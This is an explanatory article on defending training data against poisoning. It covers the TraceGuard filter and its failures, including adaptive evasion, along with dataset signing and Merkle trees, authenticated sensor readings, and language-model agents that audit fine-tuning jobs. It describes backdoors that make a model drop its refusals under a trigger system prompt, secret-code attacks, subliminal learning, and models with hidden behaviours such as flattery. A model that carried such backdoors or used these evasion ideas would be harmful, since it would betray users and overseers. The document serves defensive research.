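Let $J$ measure how strongly a trained model shows the behaviour the attacker wants. The attack succeeds only if the poison raises $J$ by at least some amount $\kappa$. Li and colleagues write the increase as

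$$\Delta J = R + \varepsilon \sum_z I(z)$$

Here $\varepsilon$ is the poisoning rate, and $z$ is a pattern that several poisons share, such as a trigger or a false association between two concepts. $I(z)$ is the joint influence of the poisons that carry the pattern, and $R$ is everything that the sum leaves out. If $R$ is too small to produce the attack by itself and there are $m$ patterns, at least one pattern must satisfy

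$$I(z) \geq \frac{\kappa - |R|}{\varepsilon m}$$

The smaller the poison set, the more influence its patterns need.

$I(z)$ depends on how many poisons carry the pattern and on how hard, on average, they push the model towards the attacker's goal. The average push is large only if the individual pushes point the same way. Within one layer of a network, the alignment of two samples' pushes is the similarity of their representations multiplied by the similarity of the changes they make to the layer's output. Poisons with a common target should already change the output in similar ways, so Li and colleagues look for unusual similarities between samples' representations. An attacker can make every image-text pair look plausible on its own, but the attack fails if the poisons share no pattern or their effects cancel out.

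One weak point of the argument is its assumption that influences roughly add up. *On the Accuracy of Influence Functions for Measuring Group Effects* (Koh, Ang and colleagues, 2019) tested additive estimates by removing groups of 0.25% to 25% of the training data from linear classifiers. The estimates ranked the groups almost correctly, with rank correlations of 0.89 to 0.99, but were often far too small. For neural networks, *If Influence Functions are the Answer, Then What is the Question?* (Bae, Ng and colleagues, 2022) reports that such estimates often match actual retraining poorly, although they remain useful for finding influential or mislabelled samples. $R$ may therefore be large, in which case the inequality guarantees nothing.

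The other weak point is the step from influence to something a defender can measure. Computing $I(z)$ requires knowing the poisons and training the model, so Li and colleagues look for traces of influence in the data instead. They present the link between these traces and influence as a prediction to test.

### Six features of a sample

TraceGuard passes every image and text through CLIP, a public model that turns both into vectors, so that similar images get similar vectors and so do similar texts. For each sample, it finds the ten nearest images and the ten nearest texts. It then computes six features:

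- Image-to-text neighbour support is the average similarity between a sample's text and the texts of its nearest images. A low value is suspicious.
- Text-to-image neighbour support is the reverse: the average similarity between the sample's image and the images of its nearest texts.
- Neighbour disagreement compares two walks through the data. One goes to a similar image and from there to a similar text, and the other takes the steps in the opposite order. The value is high if the walks end at different samples.
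- The image-text support gap is high if a sample is close to its neighbours in one medium but not in the other.
- Text-span frequency is the share of the corpus that contains the sample's most common short phrase.
- Text-span erasure gain is the largest rise in image-to-text support that the filter can obtain by deleting one phrase from the text.

With $x_i$ for the image and $y_i$ for the text of sample $i$, the image-to-text support is

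$$S_{x \to y}(i) = \frac{1}{k} \sum_{j \in N_x(i)} \langle e(y_i), e(y_j) \rangle$$

where $N_x(i)$ is the set of the $k$ nearest images, $e(y)$ is the vector for a text, and the angle brackets stand for cosine similarity. Exchanging $x$ and $y$ gives the other direction. The text-span frequency is

$$F(i) = \max_{z \in A(i)} \frac{\text{number of samples whose text contains } z}{\text{number of samples in the corpus}}$$

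where $A(i)$ is the set of short phrases in the sample's text.

In a hypothetical example, an attacker wants a model to describe any picture with a small coloured patch as a ripe banana. The corpus has 100,000 captioned photographs. The attacker adds the patch to 300 photographs of bridges, beaches and kitchens and appends "with ripe banana" to their captions. For example, one photograph of a bridge now has the caption "stone bridge with ripe banana". Another 20 captions in the corpus correctly mention ripe bananas.

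Suppose the filter uses three neighbours instead of ten. The three nearest photographs show bridges, and their captions have similarities of 0.50, 0.45 and 0.40 to the poisoned caption, so the image-to-text support is 0.45. The three nearest captions are "beach with ripe banana" and two others like it. Their photographs have similarities of 0.30, 0.20 and 0.10 to the bridge photograph, so the text-to-image support is 0.20. Deleting "with ripe banana" leaves an ordinary bridge caption, and the image-to-text support rises to 0.75.

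| Feature | Poisoned bridge photograph | Honest bridge photograph |
|---|---|---|
| Image-to-text support | 0.45 | 0.75 |
| Text-to-image support | 0.20 | 0.70 |
| Neighbour disagreement | 0.47 | 0.27 |
| Image-text support gap | 0.65 | 0.08 |
| Text-span frequency | 0.32% | 8% |
| Text-span erasure gain | 0.30 | 0.02 |

Five features point to the poisoned sample. Text-span frequency wrongly points to the clean one because its caption begins with "a photo of", which occurs in 8% of this corpus.

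Real attacks are also detectable with some features and not others. Li and colleagues measured the share of poisons each feature caught when its threshold flagged 5% of clean samples. Neighbour disagreement caught 90% of the poisons in Shadowcast, an attack that links one visual concept to another through plausible image-text pairs, while text-span frequency caught 2%. For Text-Guided Backdoor, which uses an ordinary word as its trigger, neighbour disagreement caught 9% and text-span frequency caught all of them. The similarity between a sample's image and text, which many data filters use, caught at most 13% of the poisons in any of the five attacks examined.

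They also made weaker versions of these five attacks with the same number of poisons. The more effective the attack, the more clearly the features separated poisoned from clean samples, as the argument implies. Results were mixed when they compared the features more directly with estimates of each sample's influence, calculated from a trained model. The rank correlation reached 0.76 for BadCLIP, a backdoor attack with an optimised visual trigger, but no feature exceeded 0.26 for Text-Guided Backdoor. TraceGuard still removed every poison in that attack, so individual influence does not fully explain why the filter works.

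### From rankings to a set of deletions

No single feature is reliable, so TraceGuard looks for samples that several of them mark as unusual:

1. Rank all samples under each feature, with the most suspicious at the top, and record each position as a percentile.
2. Combine the six features into five rankings. One joins the two kinds of neighbour support, and another uses neighbour disagreement alone. Two more take the higher percentile of a pair, either erasure gain and frequency or erasure gain and support gap. The last takes a sample's highest percentile under any feature.
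3. Count how many of the five rankings place each sample in their top 10%.
4. Choose as the base ranking the one whose top samples have the highest counts. A ranking that uses phrases qualifies only if the phrases recur near its top but are uncommon in the whole corpus. If no ranking qualifies, use the last of the five.
5. Find the best place to split the base ranking.
6. Refine the set above the split, then delete it.

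To choose the split, the filter tries fixed shares of the corpus, from 1% to 70%. For each share $p$, it computes the contrast $c$, the average count above the split minus the average count below it. Among splits with a contrast of at least 1, it picks the one with the largest $p(c-2)$. In the banana corpus, suppose the contrast is 3.9 for the top 2%, 3.5 for the top 5% and 2.6 for the top 10%. Then $p(c-2)$ is 0.038, 0.075 and 0.060, so the filter selects the top 5%, or 5,000 samples.

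At most 300 of those 5,000 samples are poisons. Refinement can narrow the set if a phrase appears in enough of its captions and is uncommon elsewhere. If "ripe banana" qualifies, the filter can replace the 5,000 samples with the 320 whose captions contain it, which are the 300 poisons and the 20 honest captions. If no phrase qualifies, the filter looks for a small group of samples with the highest raw values of a feature, separated from the rest by a sharp drop. It deletes the alternative set with the highest contrast, or the original set if no alternative is good enough.

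Refinement can greatly change the result. For MP-Nav, an attack that links two concepts through carefully chosen images, the initial set contained 5.0% of the poisons and 20.1% of the clean samples, while the final set contained all the poisons and 4.4% of the clean samples.

TraceGuard does not need the poisoning rate because the ranking counts determine how much to delete. It does not need the victim model, which the developer intends to train, because it gets all its vectors from CLIP, an existing model. Other filters that look for influential or unusual samples usually need a model trained on the suspect data. *Detect, Unlearn, Restore* (2026), a defence for text summarisers, fine-tunes the summariser on the suspect data, estimates each sample's influence and examines the top 20%, which contained 87% to 89% of the poisons in its tests. *Detecting Backdoor Samples in Contrastive Language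 Image Pretraining* (Huang, Erfani and colleagues, 2025) needed about 100 GPU-hours to train a CLIP model on 2.3 million suspect pairs before its filter could score them. TraceGuard's main steps took three to four hours on almost 600,000 samples.

### Results on 19 attacks

Li and colleagues tested TraceGuard on 19 attack configurations, using the same settings for all of them. Eight were attacks on models that match images with text, and nine were attacks on models that generate text about images. The other two came from research on image-only training, so the team paired the images in those two with class names. The table gives average results for TraceGuard and the three other filters the team tested.

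| Filter | How it judges a sample | Poisons removed | Clean samples removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| TraceGuard | Agreement among rankings of six corpus features | 98.4% | 5.4% |
| VDC | A multimodal language model answers questions about the image, and the filter checks the answers against the text | 46.9% | 23.0% |
| CLIPScore | Similarity between the image and its own text | 36.5% | 4.5% |
| Filter by Huang and colleagues | Sparseness of the sample's neighbourhood in a trained model | 7.4% | 3.8% |

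Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2023) designed the method in *VDC* to find images that conflict with their labels, so it has little to detect when an attacker keeps the pairs plausible. The poor result for the last filter is harder to explain. On a simple patch trigger, it removed 4.8% of the poisons and 5.0% of the clean samples, no better than random deletion. In Huang and colleagues' own test of such a trigger, the filter ranked poisons above clean samples almost perfectly, and deleting the top 10% cut the attack success rate to below 1%. They trained on 2.3 million pairs, while Li and colleagues used 100,000, so Li and colleagues' model may not have learned the trigger well enough to expose it. The comparison may therefore understate how well the filter works.

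TraceGuard's recall was at least 90% for every attack. Its false positive rate averaged 5.4%, ranging from zero in three configurations to 16.2% in one. When poison is rare, even the average rate means that most deleted samples are clean.

In models trained on the filtered data, the attack metric was at most 1% in 13 configurations and at most 10% in 17. The metric was the attack success rate except for one retrieval attack, where Li and colleagues measured how often the target appeared in the top five results. Two of the 17 were already below 10% without a filter, with attack success rates of 0.02% and 4.4%, and both rates rose slightly after filtering.

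The two clear failures were against TokenSwap, an attack on image captioning that still succeeded 39.2% of the time, and ToxicTextCLIP, which poisons captions. TraceGuard removed 91.3% of the ToxicTextCLIP poisons, but the attack's success rate rose from 93.1% to 94.0%. In a separate run, Li and colleagues deleted only the poisons that the filter found, and the attack still succeeded 79.0% of the time. When they deleted all the poisons, the rate fell to 1.6%, so the fewer than one in ten that the filter missed were enough to sustain the attack.

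Deleting any part of a corpus might weaken an attack, so the team also ran controls in which every filter deleted the same number of samples. One control chose samples at random, and another used ordinary measures of similarity and density. The table gives attack success rates averaged over three training runs.

| Samples deleted | Text-Guided Backdoor | BadCLIP | BadCLIP++ |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 34.4% | 67.2% | 88.7% |
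| Random, same number as TraceGuard | 28.4% | 57.5% | 88.8% |
| Chosen by similarity and density, same number | 26.8% | 62.0% | 87.9% |
| Chosen by TraceGuard | 1.6% | 0.1% | 4.2% |
| All poisons and nothing else | 1.3% | 0.1% | 5.6% |

BadCLIP++ is a stealthier successor to BadCLIP. On all three attacks, TraceGuard did about as well as a perfect filter, so its success comes from which samples it deletes. A version that averaged the six features into one ranking and deleted the same number of samples left attack success rates of 24% to 100% on five attacks, compared with at most 3.2% for the full method.

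Filtering also lowered performance on ordinary tasks by 18.8 percentage points for Shadowcast and 14.2 for MP-Nav. Deleting only the poisons caused similar losses, so false alarms were not the main cause. These poisoned pairs had apparently also helped the model learn the ordinary task.

### Changes that break the filter

The recall of 98.4% depends heavily on the conditions of the main test. In that test, TraceGuard found every BadCLIP++ poison, although they made up only about 0.3% of the corpus. Li and colleagues then resampled the data to vary the poisoning rate. At all four rates tested between zero and 5%, the filter deleted 10% of the corpus and caught no poisons. At a poisoning rate of 20%, it caught them all and cut the attack success rate from 99.2% to 4.0%. Always deleting 5% left the attack success rate at 97.6%.

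Concept-Guided Backdoor, in which an ordinary visual concept triggers a phrase, showed the opposite pattern, with recall falling from 100% at a poisoning rate of 10% to 3.38% at 20%. At the higher rate, the attack still succeeded 90.4% of the time. This may be because a phrase in a fifth of all captions no longer counts as uncommon, so refinement cannot use it. With 25% TokenSwap poison, the filter caught every poisoned sample but deleted half the corpus, including a third of the clean samples.

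The choice of encoder, the model that supplies the vectors, matters even more. Li and colleagues repeated the 19 tests with four other public encoders and the same settings. Average recall fell to 72%, 67%, 63% and 28%. For BadCLIP++, recall was 100% with one version of CLIP and 1% with another. The fixed settings may suit the default encoder better than the others. But a poison's influence on the victim model is the same whichever encoder the defender uses, so the need for influence does not by itself make poisons detectable.

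Because the filter deletes only one suspicious set, it can miss an attack when several are present. In a corpus with equal numbers of poisons from two attacks, it caught every BadCLIP++ poison but only 4.7% of the patch-trigger poisons. With four attacks in the corpus, it caught the patch-trigger poisons but missed almost all the BadCLIP++ poisons.

An attacker who knows how TraceGuard works can evade it in some cases. When Text-Guided Backdoor was adapted to evade the filter, recall fell from 100% to 12.7%, and the attack success rate after filtering rose from 1.6% to 16.5%. For the two other attacks tested, the changes that hid poisons from the filter also removed most of the attacks' effect.

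TraceGuard also deletes data when there is no attack. It removed 5% of CC3M, a collection of captioned web images, and 5% of one set and 10% of another from COCO, which also contains captioned images. When Li and colleagues mixed equal numbers of samples from these three sets and a fourth source, it removed 20% of the mixture, including 41.4% of the samples from CC3M. The total removed in each case matches one of the fixed shares that the filter tries when it looks for a split. The procedure always deletes something, because it falls back on the top 1% when no split gives enough contrast.

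Some of these false alarms may be useful. Huang and colleagues found 798 similar pictures in CC3M, all with the same caption about a birthday cake with number-shaped candles. Nobody had planted them as an attack, but a model trained on CC3M had learned them as a backdoor. When the team recovered a trigger pattern from that model and added it to other images, the model identified them as the birthday cake 92.4% of the time.

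## Accepting training data by its origin

TraceGuard and the other filters examine a sample's content, which an attacker can shape to get past them. A guard can instead check where a sample came from and whether anyone has changed it since. *AI Data Security*, guidance published through the FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center (IC3), recommends doing this with digital signatures and provenance tracking, which records where data came from and what happened to it.

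### Hashing and signing a dataset

A cryptographic hash function turns a file of any size into a short number, its hash. SHA-256, a common choice, always produces 256 bits. The same file always gives the same hash, and nobody knows a practical way to build a different file with that hash.

A signature ties the hash to a publisher, who signs with a private key and gives everyone the matching public key. Stokes, England and Kane (2021), in *Preventing Machine Learning Poisoning Attacks Using Authentication and Provenance*, describe how this works in VAMP, a system they built at Microsoft:

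1. The publisher hashes the data and labels, either all at once or in chunks.
2. The publisher lists the hashes in a manifest, a small file that also names any datasets from which this one derives.
3. The publisher signs the manifest.
4. Before training, the developer checks the signature with the public key.
5. The developer hashes the data received and rejects it if the result differs from the manifest.

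Without the signature, an attacker who can replace the data could often replace the hashes too. Stokes and colleagues assume that the computers and keys used for signing are secure, and did not test the system against an attack.

This guard has no suspicion threshold to tune, but it still raises false alarms because it rejects harmless changes along with malicious ones. *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* proposes publishing a hash of the image with each link in a dataset, which would expose images swapped through expired domains. But websites also resize and re-encode their images, which changes the hash. Of the 3.3 million images in CC3M, 2.9 million were still online in 2023, and only 1.1 million of those matched their original hashes. The check would discard the other 1.8 million, although the paper found no evidence that anyone had carried out the attack. A perceptual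 hash tolerates small changes and would keep more images, but an attacker can craft a poisoned image that matches it.

Checking large datasets also takes computing time. *Sentry* (Gan and Ghodsi, 2025) hashes each sample as it reaches the graphics processor and keeps a running total of the hashes from each source. The order of addition does not affect the total, so the developer can still mix and shuffle the sources. In batches of 32, authentication took 13% of the data pipeline's running time for images and 5% for text, compared with 41% and 76% on an ordinary processor. Storing the hashes made the datasets 5% to 6.5% larger. Each total is complete only after the last sample arrives, so a developer who trains while loading will have trained the model on any altered data once before the mismatch appears.

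### A Merkle tree with four samples

A single hash of a whole dataset can show that something changed, but not what, and checking one sample requires hashing all of them. A Merkle tree lets a user check one sample without hashing the others, and it helps locate changes. To build the tree, the publisher hashes each sample with its label to make a leaf, hashes the leaves in pairs, and keeps hashing the results in pairs until one hash remains. The publisher signs only this last hash, called the root.

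A toy hash function can show the arithmetic:

$$h(a, b) = (3a + 7b) \bmod 100$$

The result is the last two digits of $3a + 7b$. Suppose a dataset has four photographs of road signs, with file hashes 12, 47, 63 and 85. Label 1 means stop, 2 means speed limit and 3 means warning. An attacker changes the label of photograph 3 from stop to speed limit.

| Hash | Inputs | Before the flip | After the flip |
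|---|---|---|---|
| Leaf 1 | File 12, label 1 | 43 | 43 |
| Leaf 2 | File 47, label 2 | 55 | 55 |
| Leaf 3 | File 63, label 1, flipped to 2 | 96 | 3 |
| Leaf 4 | File 85, label 3 | 76 | 76 |
| Left branch | Leaves 1 and 2 | 14 | 14 |
| Right branch | Leaves 3 and 4 | 20 | 41 |
| Root | Left and right branches | 82 | 29 |

The flip changes leaf 3, the right branch and the root. The publisher signed 82, so a developer who computes 29 rejects the dataset.

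To check only photograph 3, the developer needs that photograph, its label, the hashes for leaf 4 and the left branch, and the signed root, but not the other three photographs. The developer computes $h(63, 1) = 96$, then $h(96, 76) = 20$, then $h(14, 20) = 82$, which matches the signed root. Each level of the tree has half as many hashes as the one below, so the path from a leaf to the root has about $\log_2 N$ steps for $N$ samples. That is 2 steps for four samples, 14 for 10,000 and 20 for a million.

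The toy function offers no security. An attacker could replace photograph 3 with an image whose file hash is 94 and label it a speed limit sign. The leaf would still be 96, so the root would not change. With SHA-256, nobody knows how to find such a replacement.

A developer who also has an authentic copy can compare the two trees to find the change. *Structure-Aware Merkle Trees for Tamper-Localizable Dataset and Model Integrity* (Ali and Cassioli, 2026) gives every cell of a table its own leaf. In tests on small synthetic files, this located each altered cell exactly. Building the tree took 4 to 30 times as long as building one with a leaf per row, but always less than a second. Inserting a row made all later rows look altered, because each leaf includes its row number. Locating the change is most useful after training, when two flipped labels might call for minor retraining and thousands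 for a full investigation.

### A signed pipeline for vehicle sounds

*Poisoned Acoustics* (Dahme, 2025) applies these tools to a classifier that recognises six kinds of vehicle from about 9,600 recordings made at Melbourne junctions. Relabelling 48 trucks as cars, 0.5% of the dataset, made the model classify 95.7% of test trucks as cars, while overall accuracy stayed at 87.6%. Trucks make up 2.7% of the recordings, so misclassifying all of them could lower accuracy by at most 2.7 percentage points. A developer who checked the accuracy for each class could notice the attack without cryptography.

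The attack may be less impressive than it looks, because the model may already have been poor at recognising trucks. Cars make up 84.4% of the recordings, so a model that always predicted "car" would be nearly as accurate as Dahme's. The 48 labels covered about 26% of the trucks in the training set. If the clean model had recognised trucks reliably, the attack should have lowered accuracy by about 2.6 points, but accuracy did not fall.

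In Dahme's proposed defence, every stage of the pipeline signs its output, and the next stage checks the signature before using it. The stages include labelling the recordings, turning them into spectrograms (images of sound) and splitting the data for training and testing. A Merkle tree then covers the finished dataset, with one leaf per recording:

$$\ell_i = \text{SHA-256}(\text{id}_i \,\|\, y_i \,\|\, h_i^{\text{wav}} \,\|\, h_i^{\text{feat}})$$

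Here $\|$ joins the parts end to end, $y_i$ is the label, and the last two parts are the hashes of the recording and its spectrogram. The training program recomputes the root and stops if it differs from the signed root. The signatures use ML-DSA-65, a standard designed to resist quantum computers, because training records may need to remain trustworthy for decades.

Dahme does not report how much time or storage the defence needs. In the only reported test, a poisoned list of labels made the program stop with an error message. If someone changes a label after signing, training never starts, so the poisoned label cannot affect a model. But Dahme also lists a compromised labelling company as a possible attacker, and such a company could change the 48 labels before signing them.

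### Poison that is already there at signing

A signature proves that data hasn't changed since it was signed, but not that the data was correct at the time. If the labelling company signs the wrong labels, every later signature check still succeeds. Berghoff (2020) acknowledges this limit in *Protecting the integrity of the training procedure of neural networks*, a proposal from Germany's federal office for information security, and concludes that developers still need methods for detecting poisoned data.

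| Manipulation | Does the origin check stop it? |
|---|---|
| Someone flips a label after signing | Yes |
| Someone buys an expired domain and swaps the images | Yes, if the list includes hashes of the images |
| A transmitter without a key sends false sensor readings | Yes |
| A labeller enters wrong labels before signing | No |
| An attacker publishes clean-label or backdoor images before the collector hashes them | No |
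| An attacker steals a signing key | No |
| A contractor trains on different data | Only if someone also verifies the training |

An attacker may need only brief access to a data source such as Wikipedia. Many language datasets use its periodic snapshots, which copy the articles in a predictable order. An attacker can edit an article shortly before it is copied, and the snapshot keeps the edit even if a volunteer removes it from the site within the hour. *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* estimates that an attacker could poison 6.5% of English articles this way if Wikipedia did not block the edits. Hashing the snapshot afterwards would only verify that the poisoned copy had not changed. Waiting before releasing the snapshot would help more, because volunteers revert about 50% of the vandalism within five minutes and about 90% within a day, counting only the vandalism they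 eventually catch.

Attackers have already obtained valid provenance records for malicious software. In May 2026, they published 84 malicious package files through the release system of TanStack, a software project. According to SLSA (2026), which maintains a standard for software provenance, the attackers extracted a login token from a build machine's memory and used it to sign the files. The SANS Internet Storm Center, which tracks security incidents, noted that the records proved only that TanStack's system had built the packages, not that they were safe. In response to reports that its Level 3 had failed, SLSA said the build platform had not met that level's isolation requirements. Attackers who compromised a dataset publisher's signing system could likewise obtain valid provenance records for malicious data.

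A signed dataset also does not prove that a contractor trained on it. Berghoff proposes that the contractor save copies of the model during training and put them in a hash tree, along with the order in which the model saw the data. A verifier can then repeat randomly chosen stretches of training and compare the results. If the contractor falsified $a$ of $m$ stretches and the verifier repeats $v$ of them, the chance of missing the fraud is about

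$$p \approx e^{-av/m}$$

When 5 of a training run's 2,500 stretches are falsified, repeating 50 stretches misses the fraud about 90% of the time. Only repeating the whole run gives certainty.

### Authenticating sensor readings before training

Signing data at the sensor leaves less time for tampering. Alsalem (2026), in *Securing AI-Driven Systems for Environmental Sustainability in IoT Applications*, designed a scheme for environmental sensors that send readings over LoRa, a low-power radio technology. Without authentication, anyone within range can send false readings to the server that collects the training data. The scheme works as follows:

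1. The sensor adds one to a counter and writes a message with its identifier, the time, the counter and the reading.
2. It computes a tag from the message and a secret key that only the sensor and the server hold. The method, HMAC-SHA-256, is a hash function with a key.
3. It sends the message and the tag.
4. The server recomputes the tag and rejects the message if the two differ.
5. The server also rejects the message unless its counter is higher than any it has accepted from that sensor, so an attacker cannot resend an old reading.

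The tag lengthens an example message from 34 to 99 bytes. This increases the transmission time from 77.1 to 169.2 milliseconds, according to the standard LoRa formula. Sending the tag in binary instead of as text would shorten the message to 67 bytes. Alsalem did not measure the computing time or energy needed to produce a tag. In a software test, the server accepted all 5,000 genuine messages and rejected all 20,000 forged, altered or resent ones.

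Alsalem also compared authentication with a filter that removes readings far from the median. The task was to forecast air pollution in Beijing, and the attacker added one forged reading for every two genuine ones. The table shows how much the forecast error rose.

| Defence | Forged readings that look ordinary | Forged readings designed to pass the filter |
|---|---|---|
| None | About 5% | About 46% |
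| Filter on values | About 26% | About 104% |
| Authentication | 0% | 0% |

The filter did more harm than no defence because it also discarded genuine pollution peaks. The filter was simple, so the result does not show that all content-based scoring would fail. The zeros for authentication follow from the experiment's design, which let no forged reading reach the training set.

An attacker who steals a sensor's key can send readings that the server accepts. Each sensor has its own key, so if the server makes all sensors send at the same rate, an attacker with the keys of $c$ out of $N$ sensors controls at most a share $c/N$ of the traffic. With 10 of 20 sensors compromised, the error rose by about 5% for pollution and 3% in a similar test on temperature. Authentication cannot stop an attacker from warming a thermometer, which requires no key, or from jamming the radio so that genuine readings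 never arrive.

### Filtering sources and tracing harm

A source with a valid key may still behave suspiciously. *Utilizing Data Provenance to Defend Against Data Poisoning Attacks* (Sultana, Booth and colleagues, 2021), an Intel patent application, describes a two-part defence for systems such as networks of city cameras. Each sample carries a signed record of the device that produced or labelled it, the software used, and the time and place.

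The first part, a pre-processor, drops samples without an authenticated record. It then computes four values for each remaining sample:

- a trust score for the device that produced or labelled it
- the rate at which that device sends data
- how closely the device's data resembles its own data over time
- how closely it resembles data from neighbouring devices at the same time

An anomaly detector removes the outliers. It would probably detect a hijacked camera that suddenly sends ten times as many images, but it might miss one that sends a few mislabelled images at its usual rate. The two similarity measures also depend on content, so an attacker can try to imitate normal data.

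The second part, an audit post-processor, runs when someone reports wrong predictions and supplies the correct answers. It looks up the model's training data, divides it by source and measures how each source's data affected the model, for example by retraining without that data. It then removes the influence of the harmful data. It acts only after the model has made the mistake, unlike a prediction guard.

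Testing whole sources takes far less computing than reject on negative impact, which tests every sample. For 20 cameras, the audit could require as few as 20 retraining runs. It can also be used to investigate a backdoor if the reported mistakes include the trigger. But if several cameras supply poison, removing one at a time may leave enough to keep the backdoor working, so each camera could look harmless.

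A patent application describes a design but is not evidence that the design works. Sultana and colleagues report simulations on two image datasets in which a backdoor attack succeeds, but they report no results for the filter or the audit.

An audit can also look directly for the training samples responsible for a wrong prediction. *Reaching Data Confidentiality and Model Accountability on the CalTrain* (2018) describes a system in which the developer stores a fingerprint, label, source and hash for every training sample. The auditor searches the samples with the relevant label, asks their contributors for the originals, and uses the hashes to check that these match the data the model was trained on.

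Such tracing is less reliable when some classes have far more samples than others. *Tracing Back the Malicious Clients in Poisoning Attacks to Federated Learning* (2024) found that this imbalance weakened two earlier methods for finding the samples behind a mistake. Many methods for tracing poison to one of several contributors also need a saved record of gradients, the adjustments that training data makes to a model during training. According to *Beware What You Autocomplete* (2026), developers of code-completion models do not keep this record, so these methods cannot trace a malicious suggestion to its source.

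## Language-model agents that audit training data

Data with a valid signature can be unsafe to train on, so a guard still has to judge the content. Statistical filters do this with a fixed calculation. A language-model agent can instead read some of the samples, guess what a model would learn from them, and choose how to test that guess.

Unlike a collection of checks, an agent decides after each result what to examine next. *Safactory* (2026) describes an audit tool with 23 checkers for 13 kinds of risk in fine-tuning data, including flipped labels and backdoors. Some checkers use language models as judges, but a person selects the checkers in advance in a configuration file.

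### An agent that audits fine-tuning jobs

Several AI companies let customers fine-tune their models. The customer uploads examples, the company trains a copy of the model on them, and the customer uses the copy. A malicious customer can use this service to remove the model's safeguards, so that it answers requests it would otherwise refuse. Checking the data's provenance does not prevent this, because the data really does come from the customer.

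Egler, Schulman and Carlini (2025), in *Detecting Adversarial Fine-Tuning with Auditing Agents*, built an agent that checks each job after training and before the customer gets access to the new model. It can therefore examine the model as well as the data. Its verdict applies to the whole job, and it does not remove individual samples. The agent has six tools:

- The sample viewer returns one training example per call.
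- The recursive summary covers the whole dataset. A smaller language model reads 100 examples at a time and copies out any suspicious ones word for word, and a second pass condenses the findings.
- The model query sends the same prompt to the model before and after fine-tuning and returns both answers.
- The benchmark puts 330 harmful requests to a model and returns its answers, along with the share that were harmful.
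- The tailored benchmark does the same, but the agent can set the system prompt (the standing instructions that precede a conversation), rewrite the requests and decode the answers.
- The Python tool runs code that the agent writes, mostly to encode and decode text.

The agent is Claude Sonnet 4, an Anthropic model, with written instructions but no special training. It can use the tools in any order and any number of times, and it stops when it has enough evidence to give a risk score from 0 to 10. The instructions define a score of 0 to 2 as consistently appropriate behaviour, 5 or 6 as some concerning responses in specific contexts, and 9 or 10 as severe and systematic failures. The score is the language model's own judgement, since no formula combines the tool results. The company sets a threshold and treats any job that reaches it as an attack.

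In one audit, the dataset had about 1,000 examples, of which 1% trained the model to drop its refusals whenever a particular system prompt appeared. An agent reading 20 random examples would have had only about an 18% chance of seeing a bad one. The agent found them using the recursive summary, then ran the tailored benchmark with that system prompt. The fine-tuned model gave harmful answers to 51.0% of the requests, compared with 5.3% for the original model. With an ordinary system prompt, the fine-tuned model's rate was 2.3%, so a standard benchmark would have made it look safe. The agent gave the job a score of 9.

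### Detection rates and what each tool adds

Egler and colleagues tested the agent on eight attacks from earlier research:

- Two taught the model to drop its refusals under a particular system prompt.
- Two taught it a secret code for harmful requests and answers.
- One hid a few harmful examples in ordinary data, as in the audit above.
- One used insecure program code, which can make a model misbehave well beyond programming.
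- One put the effect of insecure code behind a trigger.
- One used number sequences written by a misbehaving model. Such sequences can pass on the model's tendencies although the numbers look meaningless, an effect known as subliminal learning.

The five harmless jobs used two general instruction datasets, a set of protein sequences with associated diseases, texts in Kashmiri, and insecure code written for teaching. Some were deliberately difficult cases.

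OpenAI's moderation tool, a fixed content filter, could not distinguish the attack datasets from the harmless ones. It found nothing harmful in most of the attack datasets, but flagged 10.75% of the examples in one of the harmless instruction datasets. When Egler and colleagues hid attack examples among samples from that harmless dataset, the tool flagged some of the harmless samples and none of the attack examples.

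With each set of tools, the team audited every job 20 times, which gave 160 audits of attacks and 100 of harmless jobs. The table shows the share of attack audits that detected the attack at each of three false positive rates.

| Tools | 0% false positives | 1% false positives | 5% false positives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benchmark | 0.6% | 19.4% | 29.4% |
| Model queries | 0% | 1.4% | 6.9% |
| Samples | 18.1% | 23.1% | 43.1% |
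| Samples and queries | 5.6% | 20.3% | 40.4% |
| Samples, queries and benchmark | 1.9% | 35.6% | 58.8% |
| Samples, queries and tailored benchmark | 45.3% | 47.7% | 57.6% |
| Samples, queries and summary | 41.9% | 43.7% | 51.1% |
| Samples, queries, tailored benchmark and summary | 0% | 4.2% | 59.5% |
| The same four and Python | 6.2% | 56.2% | 60.1% |

Reading samples was the most useful single tool. Querying the model was almost useless on its own, because most of these attacks show only under a particular prompt, code or trigger, which the agent first has to find in the data. Adding either the tailored benchmark or the summary to samples and queries more than doubled detection at a 1% false positive rate.

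The best result, 56.2% detection at 1% false positives, is imprecise because the false positive rate is based on a single false alarm in 100 audits of harmless jobs. At a threshold of 9, the agent with the most tools detected the attack in 90 of the 160 attack audits and raised one false alarm. At a threshold of 10, it raised no false alarms but detected only 10 attacks. Even if the true false positive rate were 3%, 100 independent audits would produce at most one false alarm about one time in five. These audits were also not independent, because they covered only five jobs.

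The same problem affects comparisons between tools. Python appears to raise detection from 4.2% to 56.2% at a 1% false positive rate, but it makes almost no difference at 5%. A few high scores for harmless jobs could account for the whole increase at 1%.

Extra tools can make an agent worse. Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026), in *AuditBench*, gave an agent different tools for investigating 56 models with hidden behaviours, such as flattering users or secretly favouring a country. With ordinary chat alone, the agent identified the behaviour in 35.5% of its investigations. A tool that altered the model's internal activity to make it more honest lowered this to 22.3%, while one that generated many varied prompts raised it to 58.0%. Sheshadri and colleagues found that an agent may use a good tool too little, fail to separate useful results from noise, or fail to turn the evidence into a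 correct hypothesis. Every model they tested had a hidden behaviour, so the results don't include a false positive rate.

Detection also depends on the choice of language model. With only samples and queries, OpenAI's o3 detected 16.6% of attacks and Claude detected 20.3%, both at a 1% false positive rate. Qwen 2.5, an open-weight model, correctly gave harmless jobs low scores but could not elicit the harmful behaviour in the attacks.

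### Disputed false alarms and changing verdicts

Some high scores for jobs labelled harmless reflected real problems. In one audit of the protein job, the agent found that the fine-tuned model answered questions the original model refused, about how to weaponise proteins. In an audit of the job with teaching code, the agent found that the new model wrote insecure code for ordinary requests without warning the user. Both jobs scored 6. Egler and colleagues had labelled them harmless because the customer's purpose was harmless, but the agent scored what the models did. A company that wants to know about accidental damage would not consider these scores entirely false alarms.

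A published audit of the subliminal learning attack also gave a score of 6, so no threshold could separate it from those two. The agent had weak reasons for this score. The fine-tuned model gave harmful answers to 4.3% of the benchmark requests, fewer than the original model's 5.3%, and the agent noted that both models continued harmful word sequences. The agent detected this attack least often. It gave some of its highest average scores to the backdoored job, perhaps because its underlying language model had seen discussions of such backdoors during training.

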